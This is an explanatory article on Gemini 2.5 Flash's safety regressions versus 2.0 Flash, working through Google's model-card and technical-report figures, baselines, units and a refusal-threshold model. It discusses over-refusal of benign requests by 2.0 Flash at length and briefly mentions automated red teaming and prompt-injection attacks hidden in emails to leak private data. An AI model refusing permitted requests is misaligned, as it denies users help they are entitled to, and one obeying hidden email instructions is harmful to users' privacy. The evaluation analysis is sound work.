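# Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety regressions and the trade-off with instruction following

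## What is Gemini 2.5 Flash, and how does Google test whether it follows the rules?

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a language model that Google released in 2025 to replace Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Google's own automated tests, it broke the company's content rules more often than the older model did. Google linked the increase to training that made the model refuse less and follow instructions better.

Gemini is a family of models that take in text, images, audio and video and mostly answer in text. The Pro models are the most capable. Flash models give up some of that ability for speed and a lower price, and Google (2025) described them in a February announcement as a "workhorse" for high-volume, high-frequency tasks. A company that wants to sort a million customer emails would probably pick Flash. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) explains that Google keeps quality up at that price through distillation,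 in which a Flash-size model learns to imitate a larger model's predictions of the next word.

Gemini 2.5 Flash added a "thinking" stage, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. In *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Flash*, Tulsee Doshi (2025), who runs product management for Gemini, called it Google's first "fully hybrid reasoning model", meaning that developers can switch the thinking on or off and cap its length. The general public also uses the model in the Gemini app, and Google has put a custom version into Search, according to *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025).

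### Versions and dates

The safety table that Google published in June 2025 covers two models named 2.5 Flash, so the release dates matter. According to Google's developer change log, an experimental version of 2.0 Flash came out on 11 December 2024, and the general availability (GA) version, Google's term for a final release, followed on 5 February 2025. The first public preview of 2.5 Flash came out on 17 April 2025, and Google published a first safety document for it that spring. A second preview followed on 20 May, and the GA version on 17 June.

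Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), two of Google DeepMind's product staff, told developers in the blog post *Gemini 2.5* that the GA version was the 20 May preview unchanged. So there was an April model, which Google planned to switch off on 15 July, and a May model, which became the GA version. Google released another 2.5 Flash preview on 25 September 2025, too late for the June table.

Outsiders can no longer rerun the comparison on Google's developer service. Google shut down 2.0 Flash there on 1 June 2026, and since 18 September 2026 it has limited the 2.5 models on the service to people who had already used them.

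### Model cards and technical reports

Most of what is known about the regression comes from two documents. One is the *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) from Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that builds Gemini. A model card is a short public description of a model, its intended uses, its limitations and its test results. The 26 June 2025 version of this card is eight pages long and compares the April preview with the GA version. Google revises its cards as models change, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page lists this card as last updated on 26 September 2025.

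The other document is the Gemini Team's technical report, which reads like an academic paper and covers the whole 2.5 family, as Google writes one such report per family. In May, Google DeepMind was still promising in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish the report after the GA release. Doshi linked to it on the day of that release, and a version for the research archives followed in July 2025. For the two months between the April preview and the GA release, people who wanted Google's safety results for 2.5 Flash had nothing longer than the model card.

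Model cards can also come late. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) came out on 15 April 2025, almost ten weeks after the model's general release and two days before the preview of its successor.

### Post-training, refusal and over-refusal

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. It can then continue a document, but it is a poor assistant. If you ask it how to get red wine out of a carpet, it may respond with more questions about carpets, because lists of questions are common on the web. A later stage, called post-training, teaches it to answer, and also shapes how closely it follows instructions and what it refuses to do.

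The Gemini Team describe two main steps. In one, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers. Staff collect prompts that might provoke bad behaviour and look at how the model responds. If the answer breaks a rule, or the model refuses when a helpful and permissible answer exists, they produce a better answer, partly by automated recipes and partly by hand, and train the model on it.

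Google then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. Part of the score comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between competing answers. The rest comes from what Google calls a Critic, a language model that grades answers against a written rubric. Google can rewrite the rubric without collecting new human judgements, so the Critic is a quick way to change what the model will and won't do.

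A refusal is when the model declines a request, such as one for a message that will scare an ex-partner into picking up the phone. Over-refusal means declining a request that the model could have answered within the rules. Google's own example, from the 2.0 Flash card, is the question "Do I sound Italian?", which no policy forbids answering. Google doesn't explain why the model refused, but perhaps guessing at someone's origins from their voice looked too much like profiling. Google DeepMind named over-refusal and a tendency to sound "preachy" as the main safety limitations of 2.0 Flash.

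### The rules, and the duty to help

Google lists six kinds of harmful content that it makes "best efforts" to keep its models from producing:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- hate speech, such as text that dehumanises members of a protected group
- dangerous content, such as encouragement to suicide or instructions for causing real-world harm
- harassment, such as encouraging violence against people
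- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus

An answer that breaks one of these rules is a policy violation. The rules apply to every kind of input, so they cover a request for suicide instructions whether the user types it or sends it as a picture.

Google lists these categories with little definition. The list doesn't distinguish a villain's speech in a novel from hate speech, or a love scene from explicit content. A very cautious model and a very permissive one would treat most requests alike, because most requests come nowhere near breaking the rules. They would differ on borderline requests, where the score depends heavily on how the test defines a violation.

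Besides the prohibitions, Google sets two positive aims, which it calls desiderata. Under the first, "Help the user", the Gemini Team want the model to fulfil the request, and to refuse only when it can find no response that serves the user's goal without breaking a policy. This is demanding, because the model must find a permissible answer if there is one, even when the request comes close to breaking a rule. The second, "Assume good intent", covers only how the model words a refusal, which should be respectful and avoid guessing at the user's motives.

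Google tests whether Gemini fails by writing content that the policies forbid or by refusing requests it could have helped with.

### How the tests work

The main figures in this episode come from development evaluations, which the model's own team runs during and after training. The team gives the model a set of prompts, and an autorater, an automated judge that is usually a language model itself, decides whether each answer breaks a policy. The violation rate is the share of answers it flags. Google bases these tests on its policies and desiderata so that the team can use the results to guide each new version of the model.

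Autoraters sometimes flag answers that break no rule (false positives), such as a history essay that quotes a racist slogan to condemn it, and sometimes miss real violations (false negatives). Google DeepMind warns that the figures in one card can't be compared directly with those in earlier cards, because Google keeps refining the autorater and changing the prompts. The 2.5 Flash card doesn't include the prompts or the number of prompts used.

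It also gives no violation rates, only the change from an earlier model, the baseline. The baseline is 2.0 Flash in the 2.5 Flash card and the older 1.5 Flash in the technical report. The changes are in percentage points, though Google prints them with a plain percent sign. If the violation rate rose from 2% to 6%, Google would print +4%, and a reader could not tell that violations had tripled.

Google also uses human red teaming, in which specialist teams look for weaknesses and check the model against both the policies and the desiderata. Because people are slow and a fixed set of prompts catches only the problems its makers thought of, Google also runs automated red teaming, set up as a game between Gemini models. Some models act as attackers and write prompts meant to draw out a policy violation or an unhelpful reply from the model under test. Others judge the exchange, and their judgements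 serve as a reward signal to improve the attackers' next attempts. The attackers have access only to the model's answers, not its inner workings, and write in ordinary language, so the attacks stay close to what a real user might type. They start from policy guidelines, trending topics and past incidents.

The team says the method finds thousands of useful examples an hour, and the failures go into new tests and training data. One weakness is that Gemini serves as attacker, target and judge, so a blind spot shared by all three could go unnoticed. This is presumably one reason Google has human experts write some of the policies that the judges apply.

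Google staff outside the model team run assurance evaluations to check that team's work. They use prompts the team never sees and report back only high-level findings. This secrecy is meant to prevent overfitting, where a model gets better at a particular test without getting better at what the test is meant to measure. Development evaluations are prone to this because the team has used them to guide its work for months. Google calls the assurance evaluations independent, although its own employees run them.

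Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google separately tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It did not run these tests on 2.5 Flash. It relied on the results for the stronger 2.5 Pro, reasoning that a weaker model was unlikely to reach a danger level that the stronger one had not. The regression concerns the everyday content rules and has no direct bearing on those capabilities.

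Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance group, weighs the results before a release. Its power is a little unclear. Google DeepMind wrote in the model card that the council "made release decisions", while the Gemini Team wrote in the technical report that it "informs release decisions". If it only advises, managers can overrule it. In both accounts, the council reviews the assurance results at that stage. The published safety table instead shows results from the development evaluations.

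### The five rows of the safety table

The table in the 2.5 Flash card has five rows, all of them automated. Google describes each in a single line.

| Row | What it claims to measure | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Text to Text Safety | How often written answers to written prompts break the policies | Lower |
| Multilingual Safety | The same, across multiple languages | Lower |
| Image to Text Safety | How often written answers to prompts with an image break the policies | Lower |
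| Tone | How objective the model's tone is when it refuses | Higher |
| Instruction Following | How well the model follows instructions while remaining safe | Higher |

A plus sign therefore indicates a regression in the first three rows and an improvement in the last two. Google colours regressions red and improvements green.

The top row is in practice the English test, since the Gemini Team labels the matching row in the technical report "EN". It is less clear what the tone metric covers. Google DeepMind ties it to refusals in the table, but the text above the table refers to the model's tone on sensitive topics, which would include answers too. Under either reading, the metric measures how the model phrases its responses, so a model could improve on it without answering any more questions.

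The last row, Instruction Following, has the most misleading name. Elsewhere in AI research, the phrase usually refers to obeying detailed directions, such as writing exactly four sentences or leaving out a certain word. Google's row is among the safety tests, and its description includes the phrase "while remaining safe". It belongs with the aim of helping the user, and the matching row in the technical report is called "Helpfulness / Instruction Following". By July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card had a row for something similar with a plainer name, "Unjustified-refusals", which covers the model's handling of borderline prompts.

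## What did Google's documents report, and how large was the regression?

In Google's automated tests, the final version of Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the content rules on roughly 9 more text prompts per hundred than Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's June 2025 model card. For prompts that included an image, the increase was roughly 13 per hundred. The changes below are in percentage points relative to 2.0 Flash.

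| Test | April preview | GA version | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to Text Safety | +4.1 | +8.7 | Lower |
| Image to Text Safety | +9.6 | +12.9 | Lower |
| Multilingual Safety | −0.49 | +1.55 | Lower |
| Tone | +10.1 | +12.7 | Higher |
| Instruction Following | +30.1 | +33.5 | Higher |

The GA version did worse than 2.0 Flash on all three safety tests and better on the other two. The gain in Instruction Following was almost four times the size of the loss in text safety, but one doesn't offset the other because the tests measure different things. For example, starting to answer questions like "Do I sound Italian?" doesn't make up for writing a page of racial abuse.

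### From the April preview to the final version

The text regression roughly doubled between the two versions, from 4.1 points to 8.7. The image regression grew by about a third. In other languages, a tiny improvement turned into a small regression.

Both columns have the same baseline, so subtracting one from the other gives the change between the 17 April preview and the GA version, which first came out as a preview on 20 May. Text violations rose by another 4.6 points and image violations by 3.3, while Instruction Following gained 3.4. Between 2.0 Flash and the April preview, Instruction Following had gained 30.1 points while text violations rose by 4.1. The trade-off on these tests was therefore much worse in the second step, where Instruction Following gained less than one point for each point of text regression, compared with about seven in the first.

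The safety scores may have shifted as a side effect of a broad change in training that had little to do with refusals. Scores for other abilities changed too, rising from 51.1% to 61.9% on a code-editing benchmark and falling from 78.0% to 72.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

Google also may not have run both versions through the same tests. Google DeepMind wrote in the June card that it had used "improved evaluations". Yet the April figures for text and images are the same ones that news articles had quoted from the first version of the card. If Google had rerun the April preview on improved tests, the figures would probably have changed at least slightly. So either the tests stayed the same, or Google copied the April figures and ran only the newer model on newer tests. In the second case, part of the apparent doubling could come from the change in tests. The first explanation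 seems more likely, because the sentence about improved evaluations looks like boilerplate that Google DeepMind repeated word for word in cards from the summer of 2026.

Most accounts of the episode quote only the April figures. *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, gives regressions of 4.1% for text and 9.6% for images. *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, an article on the news site AiNews.com, gives the same figures. The articles that the OECD lists date from 3 May, more than two weeks before the later version existed, so they could not have included its results. But the April figures describe a preview that Google has since replaced, and 4.1% is less than half of the final model's text regression.

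### Points and percentages

Google DeepMind calls these changes an "absolute percentage increase or decrease", an awkward name for percentage points. It clarified the wording a year later in the July 2026 card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, where it kept the old sentence but headed the column "percentage point increase/decrease". Google DeepMind's next two cards, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), have the abbreviation "pp" beside the numbers.

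The technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, has no such definition for its safety table, but a table a few pages later suggests what the percentages mean. That table covers attacks in which someone hides instructions in an email to make the model leak private data. It lists each attack's success rate, with an arrow showing the change from Gemini 1.5 Flash. One attack succeeded 68.0% of the time against 2.0 Flash, a listed fall of 28.2%, and 40.8% of the time against 2.5 Flash, a listed fall of 55.4%. Adding each fall to its success rate gives 96.2% in both cases, as it should, because both falls start from the same older model. If the falls were proportional, the two starting rates would be about 95% and 91%, which can't both be right. The other two attacks pass the same check. A percent sign beside an arrow in that table therefore means percentage points, and it probably means the same in the safety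 table.

The OECD entry describes the April result as "4.1% more unsafe text", a common phrasing that makes the regression sound smaller than it was. In ordinary English, this would mean about 104 violations for every 100 before, but the violation rate rose by 4.1 percentage points. Because 2.0 Flash's rate must have been below 100% to rise at all, the proportional increase was larger than 4.1%. If 2.0 Flash had broken the rules on 10% of the prompts, for example, the April preview broke them on 14.1%, or 41% more often.

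It also suggests that the figure describes the text people get from Gemini in daily use, but the figure covers only answers to a set of test prompts. The 9.6% refers to written answers to prompts with a picture, which the OECD entry incorrectly calls "image captions".

### The missing starting rate

Readers who understand the units correctly still can't tell what +8.7 points means without knowing 2.0 Flash's violation rate. The starting rates in this table are invented.

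| If 2.0 Flash broke the rules on | the GA version broke them on | Proportional increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of prompts | 10.7% | More than fivefold |
| 10% of prompts | 18.7% | 87% more |
| 30% of prompts | 38.7% | 29% more |

The top row shows a model that went from almost never breaking the rules to breaking them regularly, while the bottom row shows an already unreliable model getting somewhat worse.

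The percentage-point change is enough to calculate the number of extra violations. If a company runs a million customer messages through the model and one in a thousand resembles Google's test prompts, those thousand messages would produce 87 extra violations, whatever the starting rate. The proportional change is more useful for judging how far Google's training shifted the model's behaviour. A fivefold rise would suggest that something had gone badly wrong in training, while a rise of under a third might be taken for drift.

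The changes put a lower limit on the missing rates, because a violation rate can't be below zero. If the GA version was 8.7 points above 2.0 Flash on text prompts, the autorater flagged at least 8.7% of its responses to them. On image prompts, it flagged at least 12.9%. These rates are weak evidence of how often the model breaks rules in ordinary conversations, because the test prompts are presumably adversarial and some of the flags are false positives.

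Similar reasoning puts an upper limit on 2.0 Flash's Instruction Following score. If the score runs from 0 to 100, 2.0 Flash can't have scored more than 66.5, because 2.5 Flash beat it by 33.5 points. So 2.0 Flash fell short on at least a third of the test, which fits Google's complaint that the model refused too much.

Both models in a single table presumably faced the same prompts, so their absolute rates could be compared. Google could argue that printing those rates would tempt readers to compare different cards, which isn't valid because its tests change, but that doesn't justify leaving them out. Google also published absolute rates for the email attacks and for automated red teaming. The red-teaming rates can't replace the missing ones because they come from prompts that attackers wrote to make the model fail. As of September 2026, Google's cards for new Flash models still reported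 only the changes in rates.

Without the number of prompts, it is also hard to tell how much of each change could be chance. Suppose each model answered 1,000 prompts and broke the rules on about 10% of them. The margin of error for the difference between two models would be about 2.6 points. Both multilingual results would fall inside that margin, while both text results and both image results would fall well outside it. With only 200 prompts, the margin would be about six points, and the April text result could be chance, but the GA text result still couldn't. Google says it expects "variation" in these scores but doesn't say how much. It seems unlikely that a company with Google's resources would guide its training with only 200 prompts, so the text and image regressions are probably real changes in the score, while the multilingual changes are less certain.

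### A different baseline in the technical report

Google's technical report, dated 17 June 2025, nine days before the updated card, used 1.5 Flash as the baseline in its safety table. On English text, the violation rate was 8.2 points lower than the baseline for 2.5 Flash and 12.7 points lower for 2.0 Flash. 2.5 Flash was therefore 4.5 points worse than 2.0 Flash, but because the baseline was 1.5 Flash, readers could easily conclude that it was safer than the models before it.

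The fourth column below gives the change from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash in percentage points, calculated from the figures for both models in the same table. The last column has the GA figures from the card.

| Test | 2.0 Flash against 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash against 1.5 Flash | Implied change, 2.0 to 2.5 | Card, GA version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text violations | −12.7 | −8.2 | +4.5 | +8.7 |
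| Violations in other languages | −7.8 | +1.1 | +8.9 | +1.55 |
| Image violations | +5.2 | +6.4 | +1.2 | +12.9 |
| Tone | +1.5 | +7.9 | +6.4 | +12.7 |
| Helpfulness / Instruction Following | −13.2 | +13.6 | +26.8 | +33.5 |

The table shows changes with arrows instead of plus and minus signs. A down arrow means an improvement in the three violation rows and a decline in the last two. The −13.2 for 2.0 Flash therefore means it was much less helpful than the model before it. The figures are the same in the December 2025 version of *Gemini 2.5*.

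Gemini 2.0 Flash was far stricter with text than 1.5 Flash, and far less helpful. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about a third of that safety gain on English text and all of it in other languages. It also became more helpful. Roughly half of that improvement restored the level of 1.5 Flash, and the rest went beyond it. Image safety worsened in 2.0 Flash and again, slightly, in 2.5 Flash.

This makes 2.0 Flash an unusual baseline. Almost any correction to its many over-refusals would have raised the helpfulness score, and some rise in violations would have been hard to avoid. Someone who thinks Google made 2.0 Flash too restrictive could reasonably call 2.5 Flash a return to normal, at least for English text, where it still had fewer violations than 1.5 Flash.

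Still, 2.0 Flash is the right baseline for most purposes. 2.5 Flash replaced it, so a developer who upgraded would have seen this change. Google also set out to fix 2.0 Flash's refusals, so the comparison shows what happened to the violation rate as it did. The report introduced the 2.0 and 2.5 models together as one new family, so Google may have used 1.5 Flash simply because it needed an older model to compare them with. The report also listed 2.0 Flash in the next column, so readers could calculate the difference themselves.

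The Gemini Team write in the report's introduction that the 2.5 models "maintain robust safety metrics" while improving greatly on helpfulness and tone compared with the 2.0 and 1.5 models. This is harder to defend because, although "robust" is vague, all three violation rates in the team's own table were higher for 2.5 Flash than for 2.0 Flash.

The table also limits how large the proportional increase could have been, which the card doesn't. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a smaller model in the same table, had an English violation rate 14.3 points below that of 1.5 Flash. So 1.5 Flash must have broken the rules on at least 14.3% of the English prompts, and 2.0 Flash, whose rate was 12.7 points lower than that of 1.5 Flash, must have broken them on at least 1.6%. If the rate then rose by 4.5 points, it roughly quadrupled at most. For images, 2.0 Flash must have started at 5.2% or more, so a rise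 of 1.2 points increased the rate by about a quarter at most. These limits apply only to the tests behind the technical report.

In the April 2025 card for 2.0 Flash, Google DeepMind used another baseline, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger model of the older generation. Compared with 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash was only one point better on text and in other languages, 1.5 points worse on images, and the same on Instruction Following. Depending on the baseline, 2.0 Flash was either slightly safer than the 1.5 generation and just as helpful, or much safer and much less helpful. The choice of older model probably explains some of this difference, and changes to the tests may explain the rest.

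Results from different model cards can't be combined, because Google warns that its tests change. The one-point improvement of 2.0 Flash over 1.5 Pro and the 8.7-point regression of 2.5 Flash therefore don't establish that 2.5 Flash was 7.7 points worse than 1.5 Pro. The subtraction in the table above is safer because both columns come from one table with one baseline.

Google's recent model cards for Flash compare each model with its predecessor: 3.6 with 3.5, 3.7 with 3.6, and 3.8 with 3.7. This is useful for someone about to upgrade, but small regressions could add up over several releases without looking serious in any one card. Outsiders can't calculate the total because the tests keep changing. In the cards for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, the baseline for the tone score is also unclear, because the column heading names the previous model while a footnote names Gemini 3 Flash.

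### Why the two documents disagree

The card and the technical report came out nine days apart and imply quite different changes from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash. The card implies a larger change than the report for images (12.9 points against 1.2) but a smaller one for other languages (1.55 points against 8.9).

Changes to the tests are the obvious explanation, but Google's documents don't clearly show that the image test, which has the largest gap, changed. In a note under the safety table, the Gemini Team write that they had recently updated some tests "for enhanced safety coverage", so the results aren't comparable with earlier reports or cards. The note applies only to the two rows for written prompts. Google DeepMind's statement in the card about improved evaluations covers every row, so the image test may have changed as well. If it did, the change came early, because the April preview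 already had a regression of 9.6 points on images in the card.

Different prompts could produce gaps of this size even if the model and the autorater stayed the same. Google found that the extra violations were concentrated in requests for sexual or hateful content, mostly in creative writing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the violation rate rose by 30 points on such requests and not at all on others. The overall regression would be 4.5 points if these requests made up 15% of the prompts and 8.7 points if they made up 29%. The mix of languages could also affect the result, and Google doesn't say which languages it tested or how many prompts it used in each.

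The two documents may also describe different versions of the model. The implied change on English text, +4.5, is close to the April preview's +4.1, so the Gemini Team may have tested that version. However, the report lists the model under the name Google gave the GA version. Neither version makes the two sets of numbers agree, because the implied regression in other languages is larger than either figure in the card and the implied regression on images is smaller than both.

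Google also doesn't say whether thinking was turned on during these tests. This could matter a little, because in separate tests Google found slightly more violations when the model's reasoning was visible. But an effect that small wouldn't explain a gap of more than eleven points on images.

### Which findings hold up

The rise in helpfulness is the best-supported result. It was 30.1 points for the April preview, 33.5 for the GA version and 26.8 when calculated by subtracting scores in the technical report. These figures are close, given that the tests changed and the versions may have differed. Tone also improved in all three comparisons, by 6 to 13 points.

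The regression on English text also appears in all three results, at 4.1, 8.7 and 4.5 points. One can say with some confidence that, by the autorater's count, 2.5 Flash broke the rules on English text more often than 2.0 Flash did, probably by 4 to 9 points. But the three results aren't independent, because Google produced all of them with similar methods. If its autoraters wrongly flagged a more talkative model more often, all three would be too high.

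Google's documents all show a regression on images, but they differ on its size. A rise of 12.9 points would be the worst result reported, while a rise of 1.2 points might be noise. The model card supports the common observation that 2.5 Flash regressed most on images, but in the technical report the implied regression on images is the smallest of the three.

Two other claims rest on a single document. Only the card has separate figures for the April preview and the GA version, so it is the only source for the claim that the text regression doubled. The claim that 2.5 Flash was safer than an earlier Flash model holds only when the baseline is 1.5 Flash, and only for English text.

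Google's documents give conflicting results for other languages. Compared with 2.0 Flash, violations fell by half a percentage point in the April preview, rose by one and a half points in the GA version, and rose by almost nine points according to the technical report. It is therefore unclear whether the newer model broke the rules in these languages about as often as the old one or far more often.

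## Why would training a model to refuse less make it break more rules?

Google attributes the regression to training Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer requests that earlier models had refused. Its statements of this explanation differ in meaning.

### How Google's wording changed

Google wrote in the first 2.5 Flash card that there was naturally a "tension" between instruction following "on sensitive topics and safety policy violations", and that its evaluations reflected this. The sentence appears in news articles from the time, including *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*. According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Safety Concerns*, Google also admitted in the card that the model sometimes wrote violating content when explicitly asked, and blamed part of the regression on false positives.

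By 26 June, Google DeepMind had removed the sentence about tension from the model card. In the revised card, it wrote that the new models would more readily take on prompts that earlier ones "may have incorrectly refused". It repeated the sentence about refusals a month later in the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025), which covers a smaller and cheaper model.

Google wrote in its technical report that the 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but "over-refused on a wide variety of benign user requests". The 2.5 training aimed to reduce those refusals, and Google added that the models' new willingness to answer "can impact our automated safety scores".

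The word "tension" implies a trade-off, because a model that follows more instructions on sensitive topics will sometimes follow one it should have refused. But answering prompts that were "incorrectly refused" only corrects a mistake, which shouldn't raise the violation rate. The new model breaks no rule by answering "Do I sound Italian?", whether it says yes or no. If all the newly answered prompts had been like this one, the violation rate would not have risen.

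So the June wording leaves out the step between fewer refusals and more violations. The autorater may have flagged harmless answers, as Google says it often did. Or training the model to answer prompts that shouldn't be refused may also have taught it to answer some that 2.0 Flash was right to refuse. Google acknowledged the second possibility fairly openly in the spring. In June it still conceded that some violations might be real, though "not egregious", but no longer connected them to the training.

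Outsiders have only Google's word that the work on refusals caused the regression. Much else changed between 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, including the addition of thinking. To isolate the cause, Google could train two copies of the same model, one with the extra work on refusals and one without, and compare their violation rates. It may well have done this internally, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

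Google seems to have been satisfied with the result. Google DeepMind had listed over-refusal among the main safety limitations of 2.0 Flash, and in May 2025 it still did so for 2.5 Pro, but for 2.5 Flash it listed only problems of tone. It was still trying to reduce refusals in July 2026. In the card for 3.6 Flash, it wrote that it had trained the model "to minimize refusals for beneficial uses" while strengthening its safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse, and it didn't mention a tension between the two.

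### What the Instruction Following score measures

Google's Instruction Following test measures something narrower than obedience in general. AiNews.com read Google's explanation more broadly, arguing that the better a model understands and follows prompts, the more likely it is to comply with harmful ones. If that were true, it would be alarming, because developers want models that follow instructions better.

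Google DeepMind's model card for 2.0 Flash lists better "complex instruction following" among the model's advantages over 1.5 Pro, but the card's safety table reports no change in Instruction Following between the same two models. This is good evidence that the two results come from different tests.

The row's later name also suggests this. The safety table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) has the same first four rows as the 2.5 Flash card, with the same descriptions. The fifth row, formerly Instruction Following, is called "Unjustified-refusals". Its description changed from the ability "to follow instructions while remaining safe" to the ability "to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe".

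The new row is probably the old test or a descendant of it. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a footnote below the table still explains how to read the scores for "tone and instruction following", although the table no longer has an instruction-following row. The 3.7 Flash card has the same wording, which seems to be left over from the old table. However, Google didn't announce that it had renamed the test, and it may have changed the prompts as well.

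The new name reverses the direction of the score, because a higher Instruction Following score was better but a lower rate of unjustified refusals is better. Gemini 3 Flash's score of −10.4 against 2.5 Flash therefore probably means that it wrongly refused fewer borderline prompts. The description is slightly confusing because it refers to an "ability", and a negative score for an ability would normally mean a worse result. Google DeepMind clarified this in the 3.6 and 3.7 Flash cards by writing "Lower is better" beside the scores.

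The 33.5-point rise in Instruction Following that Google reported therefore means that 2.5 Flash gave acceptable responses to many more borderline prompts. The trade-off is between refusing borderline prompts the model should answer and answering ones it should refuse. A model could get much better at following formatting instructions, such as writing exactly four sentences, without making either mistake more or less often.

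The phrase "while remaining safe" presumably means an answer earns no credit if it breaks a rule. If so, 2.5 Flash couldn't have gained 33.5 points just by answering everything unless nearly all the test prompts had a permissible answer.

### How training rewards both answering and refusing

Suppose a novelist asks Gemini for a speech by a fascist mayor in 1936. Google has no rule against writing villains, but it prohibits text that dehumanises a protected group, and a convincing speech by this character would consist mostly of such text.

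If staff find during supervised fine-tuning that the model refuses the novelist's request, they replace the refusal with a better answer, perhaps a speech that conveys the menace through the mayor's promises and the crowd's reaction. Their automated methods for this are loosely based on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic technique in which a model criticises and rewrites answers according to written principles.

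Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the new answer more likely. For a prompt *x* and a target answer *y*, it reduces the loss, −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which is zero if the model is certain to write *y* and grows as *y* becomes less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, raising the probability of the speech leaves less for the refusal.

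The training data might also contain a request for a page of insults against an ethnic group, "for a novel". In the target answer, the model declines or offers something milder. Because the two requests look alike and the same weights handle both, each adjustment for the mayor's speech also slightly changes how the model responds to the request for insults. Google runs automated tests during this stage to catch unintended regressions, so its staff probably saw the violation rate rising as they worked.

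In reinforcement learning, the two parts of the score can favour different responses. The reward model is trained on people's choices, and people often pick a gripping speech over "I can't help with that", so it probably favours answering. The Critic can score the same speech lower for its content, or score a refusal lower for being unhelpful. Google doesn't publish the rubric or explain how it combines the two scores.

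A simplified reward shows what happens when Google puts more weight on helpfulness. Suppose a good answer earns *h* points, a violating answer loses *v* points, and a refusal earns nothing. If an answer to a given prompt has probability *p* of breaking a rule, answering earns (1 − *p*)*h* − *pv* on average. This is more than refusing earns whenever *p* is below *h*/(*h* + *v*).

With *h* = 1 and *v* = 4, training favours answering when the risk of a violation is below 20%. If Google raises *h* to 2 and leaves the penalty unchanged, the cut-off rises to 33%, so the model also learns to answer prompts with a risk between 20% and 33%. Most of these answers are fine, but roughly a quarter break a rule, which raises the violation rate even though nobody decided to care less about violations.

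The model can avoid some of this conflict by helping without breaking a rule, as Google's "Help the user" aim calls for. A toned-down speech would earn the reward with little risk of the penalty. A model that is better at writing such answers has to choose between a violation and a refusal less often.

### Moving the refusal line

A simple statistical model, with invented numbers, shows how the two mistakes depend on each other. In it, the AI model gives every request a score for how risky it looks and refuses any request that scores above a certain threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). The scores of violating requests, which the AI model can't fulfil without breaking a rule, follow N(2,1), the same curve shifted to an average of 2.

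With the line at 1, the model wrongly refuses the 15.9% of harmless requests that score more than one standard deviation above their average. It also wrongly answers the 15.9% of violating requests that score more than one standard deviation below their average. The table gives the results for other lines.

| Average score of violating requests | Refusal line | Harmless requests refused | Violating requests answered |
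|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Moving the line from 1 to 1.5 cuts wrongful refusals from 15.9% to 6.7% but raises wrongful answers from 15.9% to 30.9%. The AI model answers more harmless and violating requests alike, even though it is no worse at telling them apart.

In the bottom row, the AI model is better at telling harmless and violating requests apart, so violating requests score 3 on average. With the line at 1.5, it refuses 6.7% of harmless requests and answers 6.7% of violating ones. It refuses as few harmless requests as before, but answers far fewer violating ones than it did with the line at 1. A regression like Google's can therefore come from moving the line, but reducing refusals doesn't have to cause one.

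Each successive move also adds more wrongful answers relative to the wrongful refusals it removes. Moving the line from 0.5 to 1 adds about 0.6 points of wrongful answers for each point of wrongful refusals removed. Moving it from 1 to 1.5 adds 1.6 points, and from 1.5 to 2 more than 4. Google's figures show a similar pattern. Instruction Following rose about seven points for each point of text regression up to the April preview, but less than one point after it. This would make sense if 2.0 Flash had been very cautious, the first correction caused little regression, and Google then went further. The match is only suggestive, because Google also changed other things between the two versions.

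If Google published its absolute error rates, outsiders could estimate whether 2.5 Flash had become better at telling harmless requests from violating ones. Suppose 2.0 Flash refused 40% of harmless requests and answered 5% of violating ones. If each group followed a bell curve, the line would lie 0.25 standard deviations above the harmless average and 1.64 below the violating average. The averages would then be about 1.9 standard deviations apart, and a larger gap would mean the model was better at distinguishing the two groups.

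The next table repeats the calculation for three invented pairs of starting rates. The GA version's rates are 33.5 points lower for wrongful refusals and 8.7 points higher for wrongful answers, the changes reported in Google's card.

| Harmless requests refused | Violating requests answered | Gap between the averages |
|---|---|---|
| 40% → 6.5% | 5% → 13.7% | 1.9 → 2.6 |
| 60% → 26.5% | 2% → 10.7% | 1.8 → 1.9 |
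| 60% → 26.5% | 0.5% → 9.2% | 2.3 → 2.0 |

In the top row, 2.5 Flash is much better than 2.0 Flash at telling harmless requests from violating ones, despite the extra violations. In the middle row, it refuses less but is little better at telling them apart, and in the bottom row it is worse. All three rows are compatible with the published changes. The calculation is rough, since Google's tests use different prompts for the two scores and don't sort requests this neatly, but it shows that the conclusion depends heavily on the starting rates.

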